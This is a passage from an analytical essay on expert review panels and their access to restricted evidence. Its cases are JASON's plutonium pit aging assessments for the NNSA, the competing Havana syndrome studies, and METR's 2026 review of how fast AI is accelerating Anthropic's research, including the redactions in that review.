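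By 2009, Congress had nearly stopped funding the warhead. Finkbeiner credits JASON with helping to end it, while the Union of Concerned Scientists credits opposition from both parties. The two explanations are compatible, because members of Congress who disliked the warhead for other reasons could now answer the claim that the old pits were failing.

In 2009 the Jasons reviewed life extension programs, in which the laboratories keep an existing warhead in service by replacing worn parts with equivalent ones while leaving the pit in place. Lewis (2009) published the unclassified summary that November in *JASON LEP Study*. The Jasons had found no evidence that aging and repairs had made the warheads riskier to certify, and they thought the same methods could keep them in service for decades. But they were worried because unstable programs, poor working conditions and a sense that the mission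 no longer mattered were driving expertise away.

Lewis read this as a polite complaint that the campaign for new warheads had politicized the work and damaged morale. That may be right, but the Jasons did not name the cause. Their review came too late to stop the Reliable Replacement Warhead, although it made the idea harder to revive. Plans to replace the old pits soon returned anyway. In 2010 the Obama administration agreed to spend more on nuclear weapons to win Republican votes for an arms treaty with Russia, and in 2018 the NNSA adopted a plan to make 80 pits a year.

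### The 2019 letter

A Senate committee wanted an updated assessment of plutonium aging before the government built the factories. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018), the committee told the NNSA to hire JASON to estimate the minimum and likely lifetimes of the pits in current warheads and to say whether modified weapons could reuse old pits.

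The Jasons never answered those questions. In a cover letter to the Senate, the NNSA (2020) explained that the request was too broad for one summer study. The agency, JASON and the committee's staff had agreed that the Jasons would first write a short letter on what had changed since 2006, followed by a full study only if it seemed necessary.

The letter, dated November 23, 2019, has a little over two pages of public text and a secret appendix with the findings. The Jasons reported that the current assessments showed no "impending issues for the stockpile". But experiments over the previous decade had found measurable changes in aged plutonium, and the computer codes might not be valid for aged pits. The Jasons criticized the laboratories for giving the subject too little priority. One of the NNSA's own advisory committees had made the same criticism in 2018, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*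 (2024).

In the sentence that people quoted, the Jasons urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. They reasoned that rebuilding the facilities and skills would take so long that, even if all went well, the country would end up with some 80-year-old pits.

This argument for starting early is reasonable, but it supports less urgency than the wording suggests. An 80-year-old pit is 20 years short of the minimum lifetime the Jasons gave for most types in 2006. They neither repeated nor withdrew that minimum in the public letter. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the letter contained "no data at all on anything", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020). Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland noted that the Jasons had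 called for research into how long aging would take to weaken a weapon unacceptably, and inferred that nobody yet knew.

The NNSA also took for granted that pit manufacturing would resume, asking the Jasons what else would be prudent "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". Nobody asked them whether to re-establish it, and they did not propose a number of pits. They suggested changing the boost gas, which was already under way or complete for existing warheads. They also suggested modifying the explosive, with care, and keeping several types of warhead so that one fault could not disable them all.

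Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, suggest that the call for speed was partly a rebuke to Los Alamos for neglecting both the research and its ability to make pits. The criticism about research is in the letter, but the one about making pits is their interpretation.

### The agency that paid for the rescue

The Jasons wrote this letter while they depended on the NNSA's temporary host contract, which had about ten weeks left under its original terms on the letter's date. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 19* reported that the NNSA might keep JASON on after January 2020, depending on market research.

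The NNSA ran the program under review, wrote the questions, supplied the evidence through its laboratories, owned the report, and controlled all of JASON's income. The Jasons then recommended, without public data, something the agency badly wanted. These facts are on record, but it is only a suspicion that the money influenced the advice. No Jason or official has said that it did.

Some evidence suggests that the Jasons were not trying to please the NNSA, which had rescued them. They told the agency that it had neglected the science. GAO also reports that "independent evaluations" had identified a need for new pits as protection against aging. The two evaluations it reviewed were the 2019 letter and the 2018 report by the NNSA's advisory committee, so others had apparently reached the same view before JASON lost its Pentagon contract. But that committee was an NNSA body, so its report is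 weak corroboration.

A careful sponsor would still have asked someone else to hold the contract or review the letter. The problem is worse because the appendix is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the findings justify the word "expeditiously".

### The 2025 study

The letter led to more research. Congress told the NNSA to draw up a ten-year research plan. The agency delivered it in 2021 and expected the work to cost about $1 billion. In the appropriations act for fiscal 2024, Congress ordered the full JASON study that it had not received in 2019. The Jasons carried out the study in 2025, when their host contract was back with the Pentagon. Its two-page unclassified summary is dated March 25, 2026.

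JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) draws on the first five years of that research, including direct comparisons of aged plutonium with new plutonium, and simulations adjusted to fit the new results. The Jasons also relied on briefings from the laboratories and reports by the NNSA's current advisory committee. They concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance".

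That is reassuring about the present, but unlike in 2006, the Jasons gave no lifetime in years. They wrote that tests before 2010 had shown no degradation in the properties that matter to weapons, but that some aging effects began to appear after 2010. The laboratories are due to deliver updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon, by pit age, in fiscal 2030.

Most of their recommendations concern experiments. The NNSA is building instruments in Nevada for subcritical experiments, the kind the Jasons favored in 1995. One of them, an accelerator called Scorpius, will take X-ray images of plutonium in the last stages of an implosion. The project is late. The Jasons wanted the first experiments there before fiscal 2030 if possible, and no later than 2035. They also warned the laboratories about statistical studies that rely on old data collected for other purposes, and asked for rigorous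 outside review before such studies influenced major decisions.

The recommendation the Jasons labeled "overarching" also covers pit production. They wrote that the NNSA "must prioritize" the Nevada experiments "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with future aging problems. The word "prioritize" applies to both the experiments and pit production, which goes against the claim in SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) that the Jasons did not make pit production a priority. However, the Jasons dropped the call for speed, set a date for the experiments but not for production, and again gave no number of pits.

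The public texts don't show whether the wording is softer because the Jasons felt freer once the NNSA no longer held their contract, or because they had six more years of data and did a full study instead of writing a letter.

### Blacked out in July, restored in August

The summary was ready at an awkward time for the NNSA, which a court had ordered to study the environmental effects of its production plan. The agency published a draft of the study on April 10, 2026, held public hearings in May, and took comments until July 16. Several groups wanted the JASON summary before that deadline, and on July 6 lawyers for the plaintiffs in the court case wrote to demand it. SRS Watch, one of the plaintiffs, says the agency ignored the letter.

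The Union of Concerned Scientists had asked for the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. On July 15, the day before comments closed, it published what it had received, a cover page and two pages of blacked-out text under the heading "Executive Summary (Unclassified)". The NNSA had cited the exemption for an agency's internal deliberations, which the Agriculture Department and DARPA had used in 2019 to withhold other JASON reports. It had not claimed that the text was secret. The cover also restricted distribution to the NNSA and its contractors, citing "critical technology".

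In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), Dylan Spaulding asked whether the NNSA was suppressing science that conflicted with its program. The agency released the text on August 7, three weeks after the comment period ended. According to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026), it has withheld the full report.

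The redaction is hard to defend, because the restored text has no design details and the NNSA dropped its claim about internal deliberations within weeks. Whatever the reason for the delay, people who commented on a $30 billion program could not use the latest independent assessment of one of its main justifications.

The NNSA's motive for the redaction is less clear, and the agency has not published an explanation. It approved the 2019 letter, which suited its plans, for public release and blacked out the 2026 summary, which suited those plans less. But in 2006 it announced the 100-year finding itself, although that was the least convenient of the three. The 2026 summary also contains a recommendation that the agency could have quoted in its favor. An overcautious official applying a routine exemption would explain the redaction about as well as a deliberate attempt to hide the findings.

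### The argument over new pits

The NNSA argues for making new pits partly because Congress has required it to be able to make 80 a year. The agency's draft environmental study adds that new pits would reduce the risks of aging, and that many old ones will need replacing "in the coming years". It rejects relying only on the more than 15,000 existing pits because they are aging and would not allow new safety features. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) quotes those passages, along with a 2021 remark by Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos. Mason said that nobody could prove the old pits would fail or that they would work, and that the country should remove the doubt by making new ones immediately.

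Mason's argument is too broad, because it would justify replacing any part whose behavior scientists cannot fully predict, at any price. The better argument for a factory is that it takes so long to build. Los Alamos made only 31 pits between 2007 and 2011. The NNSA expects to finish its second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, between late 2031 and mid-2035, and its own employees doubted those dates. If the laboratories discovered a serious fault in 2030 and the government had not begun building, it could do little for a decade or more.

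The critics have used the 2026 summary mainly to attack the rush to produce new pits. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding argued that the pits are really for two planned new warheads, one for land-based missiles and one for submarines. SRS Watch wants the Savannah River plant put on hold. Spaulding and Asplund point out that nothing in the summary supports making 80 pits a year, let alone the 205 that the draft environmental study considers.

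They are right about the numbers, but some of the commentary claims too much. Nuclear Watch New Mexico told reporters that little or nothing had changed since 2006, which ignores the aging effects seen after 2010. The introduction to Spaulding and Asplund's article describes aging as a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist, whereas the Jasons said it was not affecting the weapons now. Fretwell (2026) overstated the Jasons' support for production, reporting in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* that they had recommended continuing with the production plans. They had recommended having the capability, without mentioning the NNSA's plans for the two plants.

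A rough calculation shows what the dispute turns on. The physicist Frank von Hippel traced the figure of 80 pits a year to a plan to replace 4,000 pits over 50 years, and objected that the country deployed fewer than 2,000. The newest of the old pits date from 1989. Assuming the government must replace every pit before it reaches its minimum lifetime, a steady 80 a year would have to begin by these dates:

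| Minimum lifetime | To replace 4,000 pits | To replace 2,000 pits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years (JASON, 2006) | 2039 | 2064 |
| 85 years (the laboratories, 2006) | 2024 | 2049 |

The NNSA is already late if the laboratories' estimate is right and the arsenal stays at the larger size, but it could wait almost 40 years if JASON's estimate is right and the arsenal is the smaller size. Halving the number of warheads makes more difference than the 15 years between the two estimates. The Jasons have no say in the number of warheads, and the NNSA says it doesn't either, because the president sets the size of the stockpile.

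The lifetime estimates in the table are also 20 years old. If the research stays on schedule, Congress will have better estimates in fiscal 2030, at least a year before the Savannah River plant is due to be finished. By then, however, Congress will have paid for much of the plant's construction.

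## Havana syndrome: expert panels with different access and different answers

In late 2016, American diplomats in Havana began reporting strange sounds or a feeling of pressure in the head, followed by vertigo, headaches and trouble thinking. According to the trade site DefenseScoop, staff later reported similar episodes in Russia, Vietnam, India, Colombia and several other countries. The government calls them anomalous health incidents, and the press calls them Havana syndrome. Between 2018 and 2022, JASON studied the possible causes twice, and the National Academies and a panel set up by the intelligence agencies each studied them once. The groups had access to different material and gave different answers, so the case is a rough test of what privileged access adds.

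### JASON's first study

In 2018 the State Department asked JASON for a quick assessment of what could have made the sounds and how to protect embassy staff. JASON's *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba* (2018) covers only the incidents in Cuba. The Jasons received audio and video recordings, case reports, and published and unpublished medical data, and they interviewed one embassy employee. They also relied on a published study by University of Pennsylvania doctors of 21 patients. Sixteen of them had heard a high-pitched sound, two a low-pitched one, and three no sound.

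The recordings were weak evidence about the illness. Staff had captured the sound on at least eight occasions, but the Jasons knew of only one, in May 2018, that coincided with the start of someone's symptoms.

They concentrated on two phone videos that an employee had made at home. The employee found the noise annoying but not painful, and could hear it from the living room to the kitchen. The noise changed when the employee opened or closed the back door. The lights, the television and a video call worked normally during it.

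The Jasons considered whether pulses of radio energy could have produced both the recording and what the employee heard. Such pulses can make people hear clicks or buzzing, probably because each one slightly heats tissue in the head, which expands and sends a pressure wave to the inner ear. This is called the Frey effect, and a microphone cannot pick it up. Strong pulses can also interfere with a phone's circuits and leave a false sound on a recording. To explain the videos, both effects would have had to happen at once and sound alike, which the Jasons judged highly unlikely.

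### Matching the sound

The sound was a rapid train of pulses. The pulse rate differed from one recording to the next and drifted irregularly within seconds. The Jasons concluded with medium confidence that no electronic timer controlled the rate.

They then looked for machines and animals that make a similar noise. Online recordings of a worn swimming pool pump and of a concrete vibrator, which shakes air bubbles out of wet concrete, sounded something like it. The Jasons had medium-to-low confidence that worn bearings in a machine might be the source.

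Most insect calls matched the Havana sounds poorly, but the call of one katydid, the robust conehead, came close. The Jasons thanked Alexander Stubbs, a biologist at Berkeley, for pointing it out. They did not know whether the species lived in Cuba, but papers on related insects led them to the Indies short-tailed cricket, which does. A 1957 article described its penetrating call inside open houses in the Dominican Republic. A recording from the University of Florida matched the sounds in detail once the Jasons allowed for echoes in a room.

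The Jasons named this cricket as the most likely source but did not claim to be certain of the species. They had compared the sound with a single recording of one male in the Florida Keys, and one feature did not match. They suggested that older insects or a close relative might explain the difference. They also proposed simple checks, such as looking for burrows near the diplomats' homes, asking neighbors about the noise, and playing bat calls to see whether the noise stopped.

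The Jasons offered an explanation for the recorded sounds but did not claim to explain the illness. They found that no plausible single source of energy could have produced both the recordings and the medical effects, and that the sounds were too quiet to cause lasting harm. They accepted that the patients' suffering was real. Some test results, such as abnormal eye reflexes, were hard to fake and made a harmful exposure more likely. But nobody had tested the patients before they went to Cuba, or compared them with similar staff who had never been there. The Jasons thought psychological causes might explain an important part of the symptoms. They also could not rule out that an adversary had used a harmless noise to disguise another kind of attack.

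James Lin, a biomedical engineer at the University of Illinois who favors the microwave explanation, told BuzzFeed News that the recordings could not have come from real cases, because an ordinary recorder cannot pick up microwave sound. If he is right, the recordings are not evidence of an attack, and the Jasons may have identified the noise correctly but learned little about the injuries.

The report stayed secret for almost three years, until BuzzFeed News obtained a redacted copy at the end of September 2021. The delay is hard to justify for the section on insects. The Jasons needed special access to the recordings and medical data, but they found the cricket in public sources, and any entomologist could have checked the match in 2018.

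### The National Academies' answer

By the time the cricket report came out, a National Academies committee chaired by David Relman of Stanford had published a different answer. Its report on illness among embassy staff and their families came out in August 2020, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that collects declassified documents. The committee judged directed pulses of radio energy to be "the most plausible mechanism" behind the cases, according to a CNN article carried by KEYT, but did not reach a firm conclusion.

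The committee probably had much less access to classified material than the panels that followed. The Academies generally prefer unclassified work. The committee also finished before the State Department compiled the files on about 200 incidents that JASON later examined, and before the intelligence agencies gathered their own evidence for an outside panel.

The cricket and microwave findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the Jasons mainly tried to explain a noise and the committee tried to explain an illness. The committee also ranked the possible causes, which doesn't show that the top-ranked one is likely. If an expert gave pulsed radio energy a 30 percent chance of being right, two other explanations 20 percent each, and two more 15 percent each, radio energy would be the most plausible explanation but would probably be wrong.

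### JASON's second study

In 2021 the State Department asked JASON to look again, this time at incidents around the world. The Jasons received spreadsheets on nearly 200 cases, current through May, along with briefings and secret material that they discussed in separate appendices. They finished in October and revised the text the following February. The Jasons judged in *An Analysis of Data and Hypotheses Related to the Embassy Incidents* (2022) that 85 to 90 percent of the incidents had ordinary explanations, such as noisy appliances, colds, or the onset of a headache. They could not easily explain the remaining 20 to 30 cases.

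To account for those cases, a weapon would have to work through walls from tens of meters away, affect an area of a few square meters, and leave phones and televisions undisturbed. With high confidence, the Jasons ruled out sound from a distance, X-rays and similar radiation, and radio waves below 500 megahertz or above 30 gigahertz. They could not rule out short radio pulses between those frequencies, but thought them an unlikely cause because nobody had established how they could do lasting damage without the victim's skin feeling hot.

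The Jasons also saw preliminary results from a National Institutes of Health study of 65 people. They found "no compelling evidence" of traumatic brain injury in those results. On the separate question of an attack, they wrote that it was not possible to conclude that anyone had deliberately caused physical harm. They added that someone might have harassed the staff with unpleasant sounds or sensations, and that the resulting stress could have made people ill.

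### The intelligence agencies' panel

While the Jasons were working, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and David Cohen, the deputy director of the CIA, set up a panel of experts from inside and outside the government. Haines promised it "unfettered access" to relevant intelligence, within the limits of the law and medical privacy. Her office released the panel's full report, with many deletions, in response to a lawsuit (ODNI 2023). It describes dozens of briefings and more than 1,000 classified documents. The panel also interviewed patients and saw parts of their medical records.

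Even this panel lacked some medical information about individual patients and had only limited access to the investigations of particular cases. Its sponsors had not asked it who might be responsible, and it saw no intelligence on that question. It could therefore identify possible causes of such symptoms but could not determine what had caused them in any one person.

The panel concentrated on the cases that were hardest to explain, which had four features: sudden sound or pressure, sometimes in one ear only; other symptoms, such as vertigo, at nearly the same time; a strong sense that the effect came from a particular place or direction; and no known medical or environmental cause. The panel concluded that pulsed electromagnetic energy, particularly at radio frequencies, "plausibly" explained these features. Ultrasound could also explain them, but only at close range. Psychological and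 social factors alone could not account for all four.

The panel called a mechanism plausible if every member agreed that there was at least some credible evidence for each of five steps, from a concealable source to the symptoms, and if nothing else ruled it out. A mechanism could meet this fairly low standard and still be improbable, so "plausible" does not by itself conflict with JASON's "unlikely".

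A worked example in the panel's report shows how demanding one of the possible mechanisms would be. A dish one meter across, fed with 1 watt of power, can produce about 1 watt per square meter at a distance of 50 meters. The Frey effect needs about 100 watts per square meter. Injuring the brain in the same way, with a much stronger pressure wave, might need about 10 million, which would require 10 megawatts from the same dish. If the device sent out ten pulses a second, each lasting a millionth of a second, its average power would be far lower:

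10,000,000 watts × 0.000001 seconds × 10 per second = 100 watts

The panel gave the average as 1 watt, which looks like an arithmetic error. A battery could also supply 100 watts, so the mistake does not affect the panel's point that the equipment might be portable.

The Jasons' report suggests two stronger objections. First, a pulse that could injure the brain this way would be about 100,000 times as intense as one that only produced the Frey effect, and the Jasons calculated that the victim would hear an intolerably loud sound well before any damage occurred. Second, the pulse would carry about 1,000 watts per square centimeter. The Jasons thought pulses below about 25 watts per square centimeter might not affect household electronics, but this one would be 40 times that strong, and none of the case files mentioned disrupted devices. The panel also considered other mechanisms, but the public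 version of its report omits much of that discussion.

### How much access explains

On January 11, 2022, members of the panel and the Jasons met for four hours to compare their findings. According to the panel's summary, which the Jasons helped check, the two groups agreed that the symptoms were genuine, that no single mechanism explained every case, and that something external might have caused a subset of them. They disagreed mainly about electromagnetic signals. The summary attributes this disagreement to two specific issues, but censors blacked out both.

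The panel and the Jasons may have reached different answers partly because they saw different medical evidence. The panel gave weight to blood tests taken from a few people soon after their incidents, which showed a temporary rise in proteins that leak from injured nerve cells. The Jasons saw combined results for the whole group of 65, some of whom doctors had examined years after their incidents. A brief rise in a few people could disappear in such an average. The panel called the blood data preliminary and said the proteins did not show what had caused the injury.

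Access helped with some questions. The Jasons needed the case files to show how many incidents had ordinary explanations, and the blood tests strengthened the panel's case that something had injured some of the patients. But access did not settle whether radio pulses were responsible. The Jasons and the panel both saw secret material and disagreed, while the panel came closer to the Academies' committee, which had probably seen the least. A few people served on both the panel and the committee, according to CBS News, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

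The comparison cannot isolate the effect of access, because the groups also differed in their tasks, members and standards of proof. The Jasons assessed all the reports they were given, while the panel looked for mechanisms that could explain the hardest ones. A fairer test would give two panels the same question and the same cases, and show the secret evidence to only one of them.

### Official assessments up to 2026

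The intelligence agencies made their own assessments of who was responsible. In January 2022 the CIA reported an interim finding that no foreign adversary was running a sustained worldwide campaign involving hundreds of incidents. It was still investigating a subset of cases, according to ODNI's *Complementary Efforts on Anomalous Health Incidents*. In 2023 the agencies said they could not link any case to an adversary and that a targeted campaign was unlikely. In January 2025 they said a foreign actor was very unlikely to have caused the symptoms, although an official said they could not rule it out for a small number of cases.

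Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments in June 2026. Lillis reported for CNN, in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*, that Gabbard's office had written a memo accusing the agencies of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing other analyses and relying on an ethically flawed medical study. If those charges are true, the agencies had less reason to be confident that no foreign government was involved, but that would not show that one was involved.

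Near the end of the Biden administration, the U.S. government secretly bought a device for more than $10 million. It produces pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts, and some officials thought it might resemble whatever had caused some of the injuries. The device makes a portable source more believable, but Lillis reports no evidence that anyone used one like it on American staff.

In July 2026 the Pentagon renamed the team that handles these cases the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team. It also announced that it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected, its first payments under the HAVANA Act, a compensation law. Officials who doubted foreign involvement had also supported compensation, so the payments do not depend on settling the scientific dispute. The team's new name is harder to defend because it presupposes that directed energy was the cause, the explanation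 on which the Jasons and the intelligence agencies' panel disagreed.

On December 8, a House committee accused the intelligence agencies of playing down the cases for years. By then more than 1,400 federal officials had reported symptoms, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*.

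## An outside review of AI research speed at Anthropic in 2026

From August to October 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, studied confidential records at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's work on better AI. On November 5 they reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so readers have to take much of that judgment on trust.

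### Why released products are a poor guide

AI models now write code and set up experiments for the people building the next models. If this help produces a better model sooner, and that model helps even more, progress could keep accelerating. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Outsiders see only the models a company releases, but its staff may use a stronger one for months before release, or one the company never releases. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased model called Model 2. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8 and 50.3 percent for two earlier models, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and no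 lasting change of pace. Including the latest internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

Released products also don't show why progress has sped up. A company might be hiring more researchers, using more computing power or better training methods, or getting more help from AI, but customers would notice only that the models had improved. Telling these causes apart requires the company's own records.

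### What METR could see and publish

The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says that Anthropic invited METR to do the review. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 and included about 15 interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analyzing the data.

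METR received measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, and test scores for internal models. It also saw staffing figures, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it analyzed Anthropic's scores for them rather than testing them itself.

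METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions. Under the terms given in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Another METR team had worked under stricter terms on a different part of the August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it redacted nothing. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". That phrase overstates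 the access given for the study of research speed, because the team could not use the models, as nearly all employees who build them can.

### Measuring the pace

The main measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

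The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that test designers also apply to school exams. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results together. A common form of the relation is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

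METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. A harder problem is that ability, unlike length or weight, has no natural unit. The distance between two strong models on the scale depends on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed, so a different assumption can make recent progress look larger or smaller. METR's alternative analyses gave accelerations from 1.1 times, which is hardly any, to 2.9 times, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

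When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

The headline figure of about two is therefore a judgment based partly on the index and partly on evidence the public cannot see. Most of the METR team supported it, though METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Lorica (2026) cautioned in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not hold for more complex work.

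### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, this would mean that without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times the old rate:

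1 + (0.2 × 1) = 1.2

METR called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

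Even if employees really were 12 times faster, the company's overall progress might only double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gave a rough calculation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. She reasoned that models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and compute still does. To double the total from two units to four, better methods now have to contribute three:

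1 + 1 = 2 before; 3 + 1 = 4 now

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally in finding better methods, tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes nine times as much labor (3²). Cotra allowed for a range of four to nine times, then raised her guess to about ten because the easiest ideas run out first.

That is close to the figure in the employee polls, but the match may be a coincidence, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labor accounted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, the same tripling would take only about five times as much labor.

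The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have sped up because it benefited, later than OpenAI, from the same advance in training. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

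This is a plausible account of how the acceleration began, and METR thought that causes other than AI were important at that stage. But METR's 80 percent estimate is for a year later, and Cotra noted that Anthropic had redacted the reasons for it, so outsiders can't tell how well METR's evidence rules out the alternative. The cause affects what to expect next, because a better training method might raise the pace once, while help from AI could grow with each new model.

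### What the redactions hide

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

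Readers can follow METR's reasoning about the index, compare the trend with Epoch's public scores for released models, and see roughly what kinds of evidence are missing. They can't confirm the internal models' scores, check the growth in training compute, or examine the case for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

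The physicists who studied laser weapons in the 1980s faced a similar problem when the Pentagon classified about half of their draft, but they could often replace a disputed passage with a calculation from published physics. METR could not do the same, because published work does not show how Anthropic trains its models or how much computing power it uses.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made them harder to check. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to ask about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research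 and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The company's reason for secrecy is credible. Its competitors would want to copy anything that had doubled its pace, and wider use of those methods could speed up the whole industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry in September to slow down. But these concerns are a much stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against letting a second team of outside evaluators examine it in confidence. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to see the full report and supported a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

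It is hard to say which finding would have suited Anthropic best. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and evidence of rapid progress might appeal to investors but could also strengthen the case for regulating the company.

### The August risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its models. In the public version of the August report, which covered the period up to July 15, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

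Using the private figures, METR worked out that research had sped up 1.97 times by one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought that describing the speed-up as roughly twofold would have told readers more than describing it as less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

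Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate of 1.97, which was below the threshold of 2. It was still misleading, because the company privately thought it might have passed the threshold. Nobody could have discovered this from the public version, so METR's access was useful even though it could not publish most of what it saw.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the same part of the previous risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative.

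The threshold belongs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI and not to more computing power or other resources.

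Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate reasonably supports that conclusion but does not make it certain, because METR's range extends well below two and its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may not match the policy's.

In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The first condition covers progress the company expects as well as what it observes, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before its existing models had doubled the pace.

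## How outside AI researchers get access and who pays them

METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's records in 2026 but could not use the company's unreleased models. Most outside evaluators instead get to question a model, often for only a few days before its release, but the company tells them little about how it made the model.

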